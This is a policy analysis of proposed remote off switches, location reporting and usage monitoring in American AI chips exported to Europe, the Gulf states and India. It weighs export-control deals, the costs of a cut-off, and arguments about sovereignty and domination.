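### Europe asks Washington for guarantees

At the G7 summit in June 2026, American and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced American AI models. The allies arrived unsettled by the cut-off of Anthropic's models a few days earlier, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The scheme would have helped partners most if it had exempted them from orders like the one behind that cut-off, but US controls on such models have only tightened since, Reiners writes.

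Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western alliance for the AI supply chain. France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US export controls on chip technology, such as ASML's chip-making machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. Reiners reports that Viola mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and did not get even an informal promise of it.

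The guarantee France did receive may be worth little. By mid-November 2026, a bill called the MATCH Act looked likely to be added to the US defence bill, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). The act, enforced by US sanctions, would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, and from servicing those already there. The guarantee covered only the obligations of Pax Silica members, so the act would not strictly break it, but ASML would be no better off. The White House could decide how strictly to apply the act, so ASML would also depend on the views of each new administration.

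Even if Viola had succeeded, a promise to keep selling chips would not have covered the chips Europe already has. A buyer worried about remote disablement would need a separate promise that nobody would add or use an off switch, and would want both promises to be binding.

The EU can offer access to cloud contracts in return. Under the draft cloud law, the Commission could let providers from a foreign country compete for level-3 contracts if that country had safeguards against disrupting European services. American cloud companies would benefit, and the Commission could reasonably refuse while the US government kept the power to cut off foreign users without warning.

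European politicians have mostly described the problem in broader terms. TechRound reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe cannot depend on others for technologies that "keep our hospitals running". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires" (Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026)). Neither remark deals with tracking or off switches in chips. The draft cloud law is more specific about remote control. The European Commission lists "remote access and control", sabotage and sanctions among the risks of relying on foreign-controlled cloud providers, and the criteria require providers to block remote features that could disrupt a device. They don't cover chips that report their location.

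### The American case against digital sovereignty

According to Reiners, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, called Europe's ambitions backward and counterproductive in a blog post. Reiners disagrees and complains that Helberg did not address Europe's reasons for wanting sovereignty.

*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the American think tank ICLE, accepts that reducing dependence is a legitimate goal and praises the draft law for basing its requirements on risk. It objects that the requirements at the highest levels equate sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, owners and supply chains. Such insulation is not realistically available for advanced chips and the best AI models. A European hospital that insisted on it would have slower or scarcer computing every day to avoid an interruption that might never happen.

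Whether that is a good bargain depends on the customer. At $2 per chip-hour, the 500 chips that serve the French hospitals cost about $8.8 million a year. Suppose a fully European service cost 30 percent more, or an extra $2.6 million a year, and losing the American service for a month would cost the hospitals $50 million. The European service would be worth the extra money only if the chance of such a cut-off was above about 5 percent a year. Most businesses would probably judge the risk to be lower, while a defence ministry might pay far more to avoid even a small one. The Commission takes a similar view in the draft law, and expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

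A kill switch would make a cut-off seem more likely to buyers, so more of them would pay for the European service. Reiners thinks that fear of a kill switch endangers Washington's plan for allies to build their AI on American technology. He adds that Chinese AI models attract Europeans because they are cheap and anyone can download them. A downloaded model remains available if its maker closes the user's account, but it still needs chips, which in Europe are mostly American.

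### How much do European businesses fear a cut-off?

In August 2026 the Swiss company Proton published a survey of 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany. Three in four feared an American "kill switch" as much as a ransomware attack, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*. More than half (54.5 percent) expected to survive no more than a day without American cloud and digital services. Fewer than half had a tested and documented plan for keeping their business running.

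Proton has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells email and file storage as alternatives to American services and has just launched a product to keep businesses working during such a cut-off. TechRadar does not explain how Proton chose the businesses or worded the questions. Some of the answers also look exaggerated, because the refiner Nayara survived eight days without Microsoft's services. A smaller company might not have.

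The survey covered cloud and digital services, so it provides little evidence of how businesses would view a kill switch built into a chip. In this debate, "kill switch" can mean almost any sudden loss of American technology. TechRadar describes one scenario in which Europe itself stops American companies from operating there, in retaliation for American trade measures.

Reiners considers the fear of remote disablement overblown. He is probably right about the AI chips that Europeans already own, but he is less convincing about American services, because European customers have lost access to these at short notice. Europeans have continued to buy American hardware despite the fear, and Reiners expects them to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

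## The positions of the Gulf states and India

A German or French company can buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. A Saudi company needs a licence, and an Emirati company needs either a licence or a place on a US list of approved buyers. Gulf governments have therefore had to negotiate for their chips, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has agreed to US monitoring that goes well beyond location reporting. India can now buy as freely as most of Europe, but in January 2025 the US government planned to cap its purchases.

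### The tier rule and what replaced it

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to dozens of countries it considered risky. A briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among them, but not India. The requirement also applied to the UAE because it belonged to one of the same country groups.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the controls to the whole world. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the middle of its three tiers, where each country's imports would have been capped at roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a technology agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs would not have counted towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could also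 have applied for its own allowance, which would have risen to about 320,000 GPUs over two years.

The rule already offered more chips in return for more control. Goldman suggested at the time that Trump might want to use licences to bargain with the capped countries, and his administration soon did so in the Gulf. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the change let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

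Morrison Foerster notes that until the rule was formally withdrawn in November 2026, companies were unsure which parts of it still mattered. Trump added to the confusion in November 2025 by saying in a television interview that only the United States would get Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Experts told S&P Global (2025) that they did not know whether he meant to keep the chips on American soil or only away from China. His Commerce Department approved Blackwell exports to the Gulf that month.

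By early December 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Buyer | Does it need a US licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| UAE ministries and armed forces | No |
| The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies in the UAE, including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI | No |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Yes |
| Companies in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
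| Companies in India | Generally no |

The exceptions for India are those that apply worldwide to companies with Chinese parents and to the data centres that serve them. India's position could change quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, may add countries to the five that the November rule singles out over diversion.

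### What the UAE agreed to

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so a promise by G42 is close to a promise by the state.

G42 first broke with China, removing Huawei's equipment from its operations. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The two companies consulted both governments and drew up a binding agreement that set standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

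In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Commerce Department said the campus would begin with a 1-gigawatt data centre and meet "robust US security standards". According to TNW, the partnership permits the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

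The Emirati companies that buy the chips must follow a set of rules called the Regulated Technology Environment. The rules cover physical security, cybersecurity and regular audits, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. G42 designed the system, which was approved under US government guidelines, according to the company's announcement, published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

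By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to the Common Operating Picture, a system much more intrusive than a ping. A ping can show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi, but this system is supposed to show who is using it there. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* explains that the system uses cryptography to track every job on the chips and every "token" (a small piece of text or other data that an AI model processes), and continuously checks that only authorised customers use the chips.

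The embassy calls the system a pilot, while *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) treats it as already working. Neither account explains how much detail American officials see or mentions any power to stop a job. Software that checks each customer could probably also be set to refuse one, so control of the list of authorised users would matter a great deal, but no published document specifies who has it.

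Helberg, the State Department official who criticised Europe's sovereignty plans, has promoted the system and describes it as voluntary, but G42 agreed to it while waiting for chips that the US government could withhold. Helberg also told Congress that the system might spread to other members of Pax Silica, which the UAE joined in January 2026. The UAE's concession could then become a normal condition of sale for other buyers.

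### Saudi Arabia's smaller bargain

Humain, the main Saudi AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On 19 November 2025 it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the US government authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them.

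In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 GPUs, to start by the end of the year and grow from mid-2027. It would need up to 84 megawatts, 50 of which would serve an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are divided in the same proportion as the power, the unnamed American company will use about 16,000 of them, leaving about 11,000 for everyone else.

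AMD also supplies Humain, and its systems began serving Humain's customers in August 2026 (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). This protects Humain against shortages of Nvidia's products or faults in them. It offers little protection against action by the US government, because both suppliers are American and subject to the same export rules.

### How much would a switch add in the Gulf?

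The US government already has considerable power over chips in the UAE because American companies will run most of them. G42 is building the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE data centre, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The US government could cut off an Emirati ministry that rented computing power there by ordering the operator to close the ministry's account. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of such an order in June 2026.

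If the UAE receives the full 500,000 chips in a year, divided as Reuters reported, American companies would run 400,000 of them and G42 would own the other 100,000. A remote off switch would add almost nothing to Washington's power over the American companies' customers. It would add much more to its power over G42, whose staff could otherwise keep their chips running in defiance of an American order.

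A switch would also let the United States disable the American-run chips planned for the UAE if the Emirati government seized them. In a serious quarrel, the government could send soldiers into the data centres, expel the American staff and install its own software. Without a switch, the chips would still work, and the United States could do little except refuse to supply more. A seizure is unlikely between such close partners, but data centres last for decades and alliances can change. American officials who worry about putting so much computing power in one foreign country might therefore find a switch more attractive in the UAE than in Europe, where the chips are more scattered.

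Washington controls G42's own chips mainly by deciding whether the company can buy more. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) made these purchases licence-free from 10 July 2026. It gives G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until 6 April 2027 to become American companies or apply for a new approval. If BIS does nothing, their permission lapses. An offline licence also lapses by default, but this permission covers future purchases, so chips already installed would keep running.

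Bloomberg has reported, according to TNW, that G42 executives have discussed selling a majority of the company to American investors. G42 declined to comment, and the talks may come to nothing. A sale would probably secure G42's access to chips for longer, but it would also put an American owner, who has to obey American orders, in charge of them. The UAE would give up more control that way than by letting a server in Dubai ping the chips. After the sale, a remote off switch would add little to Washington's power unless the Emirati side refused to cooperate with the new owner.

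Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government is known to have said whether it would accept an off switch. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says his country is "not hedging" and is "all in on American tech". The UAE would probably accept location reporting, since it has already agreed to something more intrusive. It is much less certain that the UAE would accept a switch, because a switch could stop a ministry's computers even when nothing was wrong, while monitoring embarrasses a government only if something is wrong.

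### Does accepting control bring more chips?

Supporters of tracking argue that a buyer who accepts it can get more chips and get them sooner. An American official who can see where the chips are and who uses them has less reason to refuse a sale. The same argument could apply to a remote off switch, which would reassure officials that they could correct a mistake.

The bargain could be good even for a cautious buyer. If accepting a switch brings a data centre into service a year earlier, the buyer gains a year of computing, far more than it would lose in a one-month shutdown. But Almheiri reports that the UAE's president wants AI agents to run half of all federal government operations within two years. A shutdown after that could do harm far beyond the rental value of the chips.

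The UAE's experience is the best available test of the argument:

| Date | What the Emirati side accepted | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Removal of Huawei equipment, audits by Microsoft | $1.5 billion of investment |
| May 2025 | Security rules and regular audits | A framework for up to 500,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting conditions | Approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s |
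| February 2026 | Monitoring of who uses the chips | The first deliveries, in May 2026 |
| July 2026 | No new technical condition announced | Licence-free purchases, with an expiry date for G42 |

The UAE has much better access to AI chips than it did in 2024. The State Department has also linked this access to monitoring. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), it promised continued supplies of chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

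However, the UAE did not announce the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips until a full year after the agreement. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences went to American customers such as Oracle for their projects in the UAE. G42 was not licensed to receive chips until November, and then only 35,000, about a third of the 100,000 a year it was reportedly due.

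Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received permission for the same number of chips on the same day, but Humain has not announced any system like the Common Operating Picture. Intrusive monitoring therefore does not seem to have been necessary at that stage. In July 2026 the UAE moved ahead and Saudi Arabia did not, which might look like a reward for the extra monitoring.

But by then the UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In the July rule, Washington praised the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the new treatment to the country's growing role in American strategy in the region. The rule also opened access to military equipment and satellites, which are unrelated to monitoring AI chips.

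At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Democrats raised another possible motive. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the stake had bought access, and TNW notes that nobody has found any improper conduct.

India's case further weakens the exchange argument. In July the UAE joined a group of export-control partners that already included India, South Korea and many European states, none of which had agreed to let American officials monitor who uses their chips. Accepting control mostly helped the UAE overcome a barrier that its competitors did not face. Its terms are still worse than theirs, because most Emirati companies need a licence and G42's exemption expires after nine months.

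Accepting control therefore probably speeds up sales to a buyer that Washington distrusts, but it has not brought G42 permanent access. None of the published Gulf agreements includes an off switch, so nobody knows how many chips a buyer could get by accepting one. A buyer considering this trade would want the chips delivered before the switch took effect, or at least a promise that the approval would not expire while the switch remained.

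### India's computing programme

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share pays for computing. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and by the end of 2025 the programme had about 38,000. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in February 2026 that the programme would add another 20,000.

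Private companies approved by the government, such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Tata Communications, own most of these chips and rent them to Indian start-ups, universities and public bodies. The government pays up to 40 percent of the cost. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) per GPU-hour, well below the usual market price.

Most of the programme's chips are Nvidia's, and the others come largely from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. Using several designers gives the programme some protection if one of them has a problem, but all five are American. India has many chip designers, but most of them work for foreign firms, and its first large commercial chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, will make much older kinds of chip. Vaishnaw said in early 2025 that India could have its own GPU in three to five years. Even then, the chip will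 probably have to be made in a foreign factory, which may bring it under American export rules.

Indian companies are also installing AI chips outside the public programme, and American cloud companies are building large data centres in the country. These American companies could cut off Indian customers on Washington's orders, as they could in the Gulf. The IndiaAI Mission is partly a way for India to have computing power that American companies do not run.

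### Strategic autonomy and chips

Indian governments describe their foreign policy as one of strategic autonomy. India works closely with the United States in some areas but joins no military alliance and reserves the right to deal with American rivals. For example, it is the world's largest buyer of Russian weapons and also holds naval exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia.

This policy has not kept India out of US-led technology groups. India was not among the first members of Pax Silica in December 2025 but signed the declaration in February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi. Earlier that month, the two governments had said in a joint trade statement that they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. Neither document guarantees India a specific number of chips. The EU also failed to get such a guarantee when it joined, which suggests that membership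 alone offers little protection.

American pressure on India has had mixed results. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it to punish India for buying Russian oil. He removed that half in February 2026, saying that India had agreed to stop. The Indian government did not publicly confirm the promise in those terms. India held out for six months against tariffs that cost its exporters billions of dollars. A threat to shut off some rented GPUs would therefore probably not change its position on a major foreign policy question, though it might on a smaller one.

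India has faced a similar choice about computers before. In the 1980s it wanted to buy an American Cray supercomputer. Washington approved only a weaker model, on the condition that India use it for weather forecasting and not weapons research. India accepted, but in 1988 it also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which still attributes its origins to the American refusal. C-DAC completed India's first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. The restriction gave Washington some control for a few years and helped to create an Indian competitor.

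More recent Indian rules show how the government treats equipment that a foreign party might control. Since 2021, telecoms operators have had to buy from sources that a national security official has approved. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to Indian laboratories before selling a new model. The camera rule applies to every manufacturer, though officials were mainly worried about Chinese ones.

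A similar rule for AI chips would address the worry about a hidden switch, but India would struggle to impose it. At $25,000 each, the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips would cost $950 million, less than 1 percent of the sales Nvidia expects in one quarter. Camera makers cannot easily ignore the Indian market, but Nvidia could refuse to hand over its firmware and sell the same chips elsewhere within weeks, at least while they remain scarce.

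Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy's accounts in July 2025 gave Indians a concrete example of a cut-off. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank in Delhi, later called for a national programme to replace American operating systems and cloud services, warning that Washington could block them. The central government has moved the email accounts of about 1.2 million employees to a system run by Zoho, an Indian software company. These steps concern software and online services, which India can replace much more easily than chips.

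The Indian government does not appear to have taken a public position on location reporting or kill switches in AI chips, so its view has to be inferred. It would probably tolerate location reporting if an Indian body held the records and American officials learned only whether chips were missing. It would have little reason to accept the Emirati kind of monitoring, because it can already buy chips without a licence and because its courts, opposition parties and press would ask why American officials were watching Indian start-ups. It would very probably reject a kill switch in chips it pays for, unless all American-designed chips had one and India had no choice.

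### What a month without the chips would cost

The table compares the effects on the three buyers if someone disabled their locally owned chips for 30 days. It uses the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, which is low for the newest chips.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the example | The 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025 | The 27,000 announced by Humain in 2026, once installed | The 38,000 in the IndiaAI Mission |
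| Rental value lost | $50 million | $39 million | $55 million |
| Who would notice first | Government departments and G42's business customers | Humain's customers, including an American company | Start-ups, universities and researchers |
| Quickest alternative | Computing rented from American companies | AMD chips, if the order covered only Nvidia's | Chips from other American designers, if the order spared them |
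| Main source of bargaining power | Investment, energy and help against Iran | Investment and energy | A large market and a US need for partners against China |

The sums are small and similar for all three governments, and they matter less than who uses the chips. Most of India's subsidised chips train models or support research, which can usually wait a month, though a start-up with little cash might not survive that long. India's national identity and digital payment systems run mainly on ordinary processors and would keep working. The UAE would probably suffer the least of the three from a shutdown today, but the most in a few years if it does move half of its government's operations to AI agents and runs them on G42's chips.

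The Gulf states also have some protection because Americans will use many of the same data centres. If Washington stopped every chip on the Abu Dhabi campus, it would cut off OpenAI and Oracle as well as the Emirati government. About 60 percent of the computing power in Humain's October programme is for its American customer. A switch that could stop individual chips would remove this protection, so Gulf buyers offered a switch would have good reason to insist on one that could only shut down a whole site.

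If its chips were disabled, the UAE could also delay investments or deny the United States military help, but Americans would not feel the effect for weeks or months. It also has few other suppliers. G42 has removed its Huawei equipment, and returning to Chinese suppliers would probably end its access to American chips for good. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that Gulf governments' immediate concern is whether turmoil at the top of Nvidia will make Washington slower to approve exports. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts she interviewed, expects Nvidia to pay more attention to checks on how Gulf customers use its chips.

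India could wait longer than the Gulf states and would lose less by refusing a remote off switch, because its programme is small and its access does not depend on a special agreement. But it has invested far less in the United States, and few American companies depend on the chips in its public programme. Washington could disable those chips with little harm to American interests, which makes them an easier target than the Gulf's. India's best protection is to keep buying chips without a switch while it still can, and to spread them among enough owners and designers that no order to one company could disable them all.

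## Whether a state can accept a foreign switch and stay sovereign

A foreign off switch in a country's AI chips seems an obvious threat to its sovereignty. The strength of this objection depends on what sovereignty means, what the chips do, who controls the switch and what the country would give up by refusing it.

### Legal and operational sovereignty

Legal sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its independence from the authority of other states. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) describes the state in international law as a body that claims the sole right to use force inside its borders and the right to represent its people abroad. A state can have both rights and still depend heavily on foreigners. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ran their electricity grids in step with Russia's until February 2025, with operators in Moscow controlling the frequency,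 and were still regarded as sovereign states.

Operational sovereignty is a state's ability to keep essential systems running without a foreign party's permission. The Baltic states lacked some of it while their electricity grids depended on Russia, so they spent years preparing to join the European grid.

A foreign off switch mainly affects operational sovereignty. A government that buys chips with a switch can still make laws, judge disputes and sign treaties. But using the switch could raise a legal problem. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. If American officials had a stop command sent to a data centre in Frankfurt, Germany could argue that they had broken this rule. Germany would have a weaker case if the officials let a licence run out, because they would have done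 nothing on German soil. States also disagree about remote operations that cause no physical damage. France says they can violate its sovereignty, while Britain recognises no such general rule.

### The objection in four steps

The objection is easier to test as an argument with four premises:

1. The state relies on the chips for essential functions.
2. A foreign party can stop the chips without the state's consent.
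3. The power to stop them already subjects the state to that party, even if nobody uses it.
4. A state should refuse subjection that it can avoid.

If all four are true, the state should refuse the chips.

### Does the state rely on the chips?

Suppose a university, a hospital group and an air-defence unit in the same country each have 500 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, each uses $720,000 of computing a month. If the university lost its chips for a month, its climate researchers would publish late. The hospitals could ask their radiologists to read scans by hand, but would soon build up a backlog if they had cut staff because of AI. The air-defence unit might fail to identify an incoming drone within minutes of losing its chips. The state therefore relies on the air-defence unit's chips, relies partly on the hospitals' chips and does not rely on the university's.

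Reliance can also grow after the purchase. A cluster that a ministry buys for research may be running its flood warnings three years later, without anyone having decided to make it essential. A buyer should therefore consider what the chips could be used for over their whole life.

A switch could block only some uses of a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could require a valid licence only for certain computations, such as those above a set size. A limit aimed at training the largest AI models would not affect the hospitals' scans. This would protect the hospitals only if the supplier could not lower the limit later.

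### Does signing the contract count as consent?

A government that knowingly buys chips with a switch has agreed to some uses of the switch, but not necessarily all of them. Someone who buys a car on credit agrees that the lender may take it back if the payments stop. The condition is clear, and the buyer can keep the car by paying. If the lender could take the car whenever it liked, the buyer would have agreed to depend on the lender's goodwill. A chip contract would resemble the ordinary car loan if it allowed disablement only after an independent tribunal found that the buyer had resold the chips illegally. If it allowed disablement for any reason of national security, the buyer would be much closer to depending on the goodwill of whoever controls the switch.

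A switch may also harm parties that never agreed to it, such as ministries and hospitals renting chips from a private data-centre company that accepted it. A new government that cancels its predecessor's contract still cannot remove the switch from the chips.

Consent is more doubtful when there is only one main source of supply. American companies design nearly all AI chips, and they all have to obey the same government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a similar complaint from labour movements that saw domination in the structure of capitalism. A worker who can't earn a living without an employer may be able to choose among employers but still has to work for one of them. A chip buyer can likewise choose between Nvidia and AMD, but could not escape a switch that the US government required in both companies' exports.

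A lack of alternatives does not always invalidate consent. A patient with a burst appendix can validly agree to surgery even though it is the only sensible option, but the surgeon did not cause the illness. The United States is partly responsible for the buyer's lack of choice, because its export rules can also cover chips that European or Indian companies design. Treaty law sets a lower standard for valid consent. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that one state obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but it does not expressly do the same for economic pressure.

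A buyer can still get chips without a switch, so accepting a switch in return for faster delivery would be a real choice. If the US government required switches in all exported chips, a signed contract would show only that the buyer preferred chips with a switch to no chips at all.

### Does an unused switch already subject the state?

Pettit is the best-known defender of the idea that a power can subject people even if nobody uses it. He traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because everything the slave did depended on the master's will. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as exposure to someone else's power to interfere in one's choices at will, or nearly so. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In one of his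 examples, an employer can fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, so the worker can speak at election time only with the employer's permission.

A government whose tax office ran on chips with a foreign switch would be in a similar position. It could adopt a digital tax that Washington disliked only if Washington let it. Pettit extends the idea to whole peoples, arguing that they should be free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational companies. On this view, little would change if Nvidia held the switch instead of the US government. A friendly American president would not be enough either, because the buyer should remain free even if a hostile one took office.

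Pettit requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social pressure can provide part of it. Similarly, chip makers' fear of losing customers might restrain the use of a switch. But the restraint would be weaker if other customers also disliked the target or had nowhere else to buy chips.

He also distinguishes between domination in a single choice and domination of a person, which threatens the basic liberties people need in their society. If the same distinction applies to states, a switch on chips used for research affects one choice, while a switch on chips used in hospitals or air defence threatens what any state must be able to do. An unused switch therefore dominates a state more seriously the more the state relies on the chips.

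Critics reply that Pettit's account implies that domination is almost everywhere. The political scientist Keith Dowding, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that some group of people could always band together to stop any person from doing something. Similarly, a large group of countries could cut off any small one, and the United States could bomb a data centre whose chips had no switch. If such possibilities count as domination, small states are already dominated and a switch changes little.

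Defenders of Pettit's approach answer that a group has to be ready to act. A class of students could drive out its professor, but no student who stood up could expect the others to join in. Diners in an expensive restaurant, however, can expect each other and the staff to help remove a homeless man. Frank Lovett, another philosopher in this tradition, calls such a group a "latent team". A US agency that needs only one company's signature is better organised than the diners. Bombing an ally would mean starting a war, with all the expense and opposition that involves. A switch would remove most of the effort and expense that now discourage the US government from stopping another country's chips.

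The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority. In Pettit's summary of his view, one person is inferior to another only if the difference in power registers with them, as when the stronger person uses or welcomes it or the weaker one submits. On this view, Washington would not wrong a buyer by holding a switch that it never used or boasted about and the buyer never feared. Kolodny applies the idea only to individuals, however, so it may not cover relations between states. For Pettit, the weaker side can be dominated without knowing about the power. If a government discovered in 2030 that its chips had contained a foreign switch since 2026, it would have been dominated for four years, provided somebody abroad knew how to use the switch.

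The older view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, is that only actual interference takes away freedom. A government that accepts this view can still refuse a switch because someone might use it, but it has to weigh that risk like any other.

The Gulf monarchies raise another difficulty, because Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can complain of foreign domination. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) argues instead that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how they are governed. If Gädeke is right, a foreign-controlled switch on chips in Riyadh could wrong Saudi citizens even though they did not elect the government that bought the chips. Washington could not then justify the switch by claiming to protect them from their rulers.

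Pettit's account is persuasive when a switch covers essential functions and one party can use it freely. But domination comes in degrees, so limits on the switch can reduce it.

### What would it cost to refuse?

A state can avoid a foreign switch by refusing to buy the chips, but this may cost too much. Suppose a country can afford 10,000 new chips, which would do $175 million worth of work a year at $2 per chip-hour. If the only chips it can get without a switch cost the same but are half as fast, refusing the switch would cost it about $88 million worth of computing a year. If a one-month shutdown would cause $500 million of damage, refusing is worth the cost only if the chance of a shutdown is above about 18 percent a year.

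The country could instead protect only its essential work. If that work is a tenth of the total, the country needs 2,000 of the slower chips and can spend the rest of its budget on 8,000 new ones with a switch. It loses only $17.5 million worth of computing a year. If nearly all the damage from a shutdown would fall on the essential work, the arrangement pays for itself once the risk of a shutdown reaches about 3.5 percent a year.

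Refusing chips with a foreign switch can also leave a state more dependent. A country without its own chips may have to rent computing from American cloud companies, which can close its account within minutes. If it buys from Huawei, it will depend on China. A sensible government would therefore limit foreign control over its computing as far as its budget allows, and spend the most on protecting hospitals, the armed forces and other essential services.

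### What each safeguard would achieve

| Safeguard | Claim it weakens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling only stolen chips | A foreigner can stop the state's chips | Somebody must decide which chips are stolen |
| Exempting critical systems | The state relies on the chips that have a switch | Smugglers would look for exempt chips |
| Notice and appeal | The unused power subjects the state | Appeals may take longer than licences last |
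| Treaty guarantees of access | The unused power subjects the state | A later government can withdraw |
| Keys held by the buyer | A foreigner can stop the state's chips | The buyer's government may itself be helping smugglers |
| Shared control | One foreign party can stop the chips at will | The other parties may be close allies of the supplier |

A switch that could stop only stolen chips would do little harm to an honest buyer, because the buyer would no longer have them. The hard question is who decides that a chip is stolen. If only the buyer could report a theft, nobody could stop its chips without its agreement, but a buyer who was secretly smuggling chips would not report them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a government that claims some of its chips have gone missing and secretly keeps using them. If the issuer refused licences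 for the chips reported missing, a government would lose the use of them only if it had lied and still had them.

The same report suggests a guaranteed minimum of computing, which it compares to a bill of rights. Chips in a small cluster with slow outside connections would always run, as would certain approved jobs, such as running an AI model that the authorities had judged safe. A hospital could then keep analysing scans during a diplomatic dispute. The report acknowledges that early versions of the technology would struggle to do this. Selling chips without a switch to hospitals and armed forces would be simpler, but it would give smugglers a reason to target those buyers.

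Notice and a right of appeal would make the power to disable chips less arbitrary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommends legal limits on the controls regulators may use, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection and judicial review. An appeal is much more useful if the chips keep running until it ends. If licences last 30 days and an appeal takes 90, a buyer who is refused renewal when the appeal begins would have its chips off for at least 60 days before winning. A foreign government would probably also want international arbitrators, since American courts have limited power to review export-control decisions.

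Reiners argues that Washington should guarantee Europeans access to American AI technology, a guarantee the EU has sought without success. If the guarantee were a treaty, a cut-off would be a breach of a promise as well as a hostile act. The treaty would have to cover the chips a country already owns as well as future sales. The United States could still withdraw, as it did in 2019 from a nuclear missile treaty with Russia after six months' notice. A notice period of five years, about the working life of a chip, would protect every chip the buyer already had when Washington gave notice. Washington would probably resist such a long commitment.

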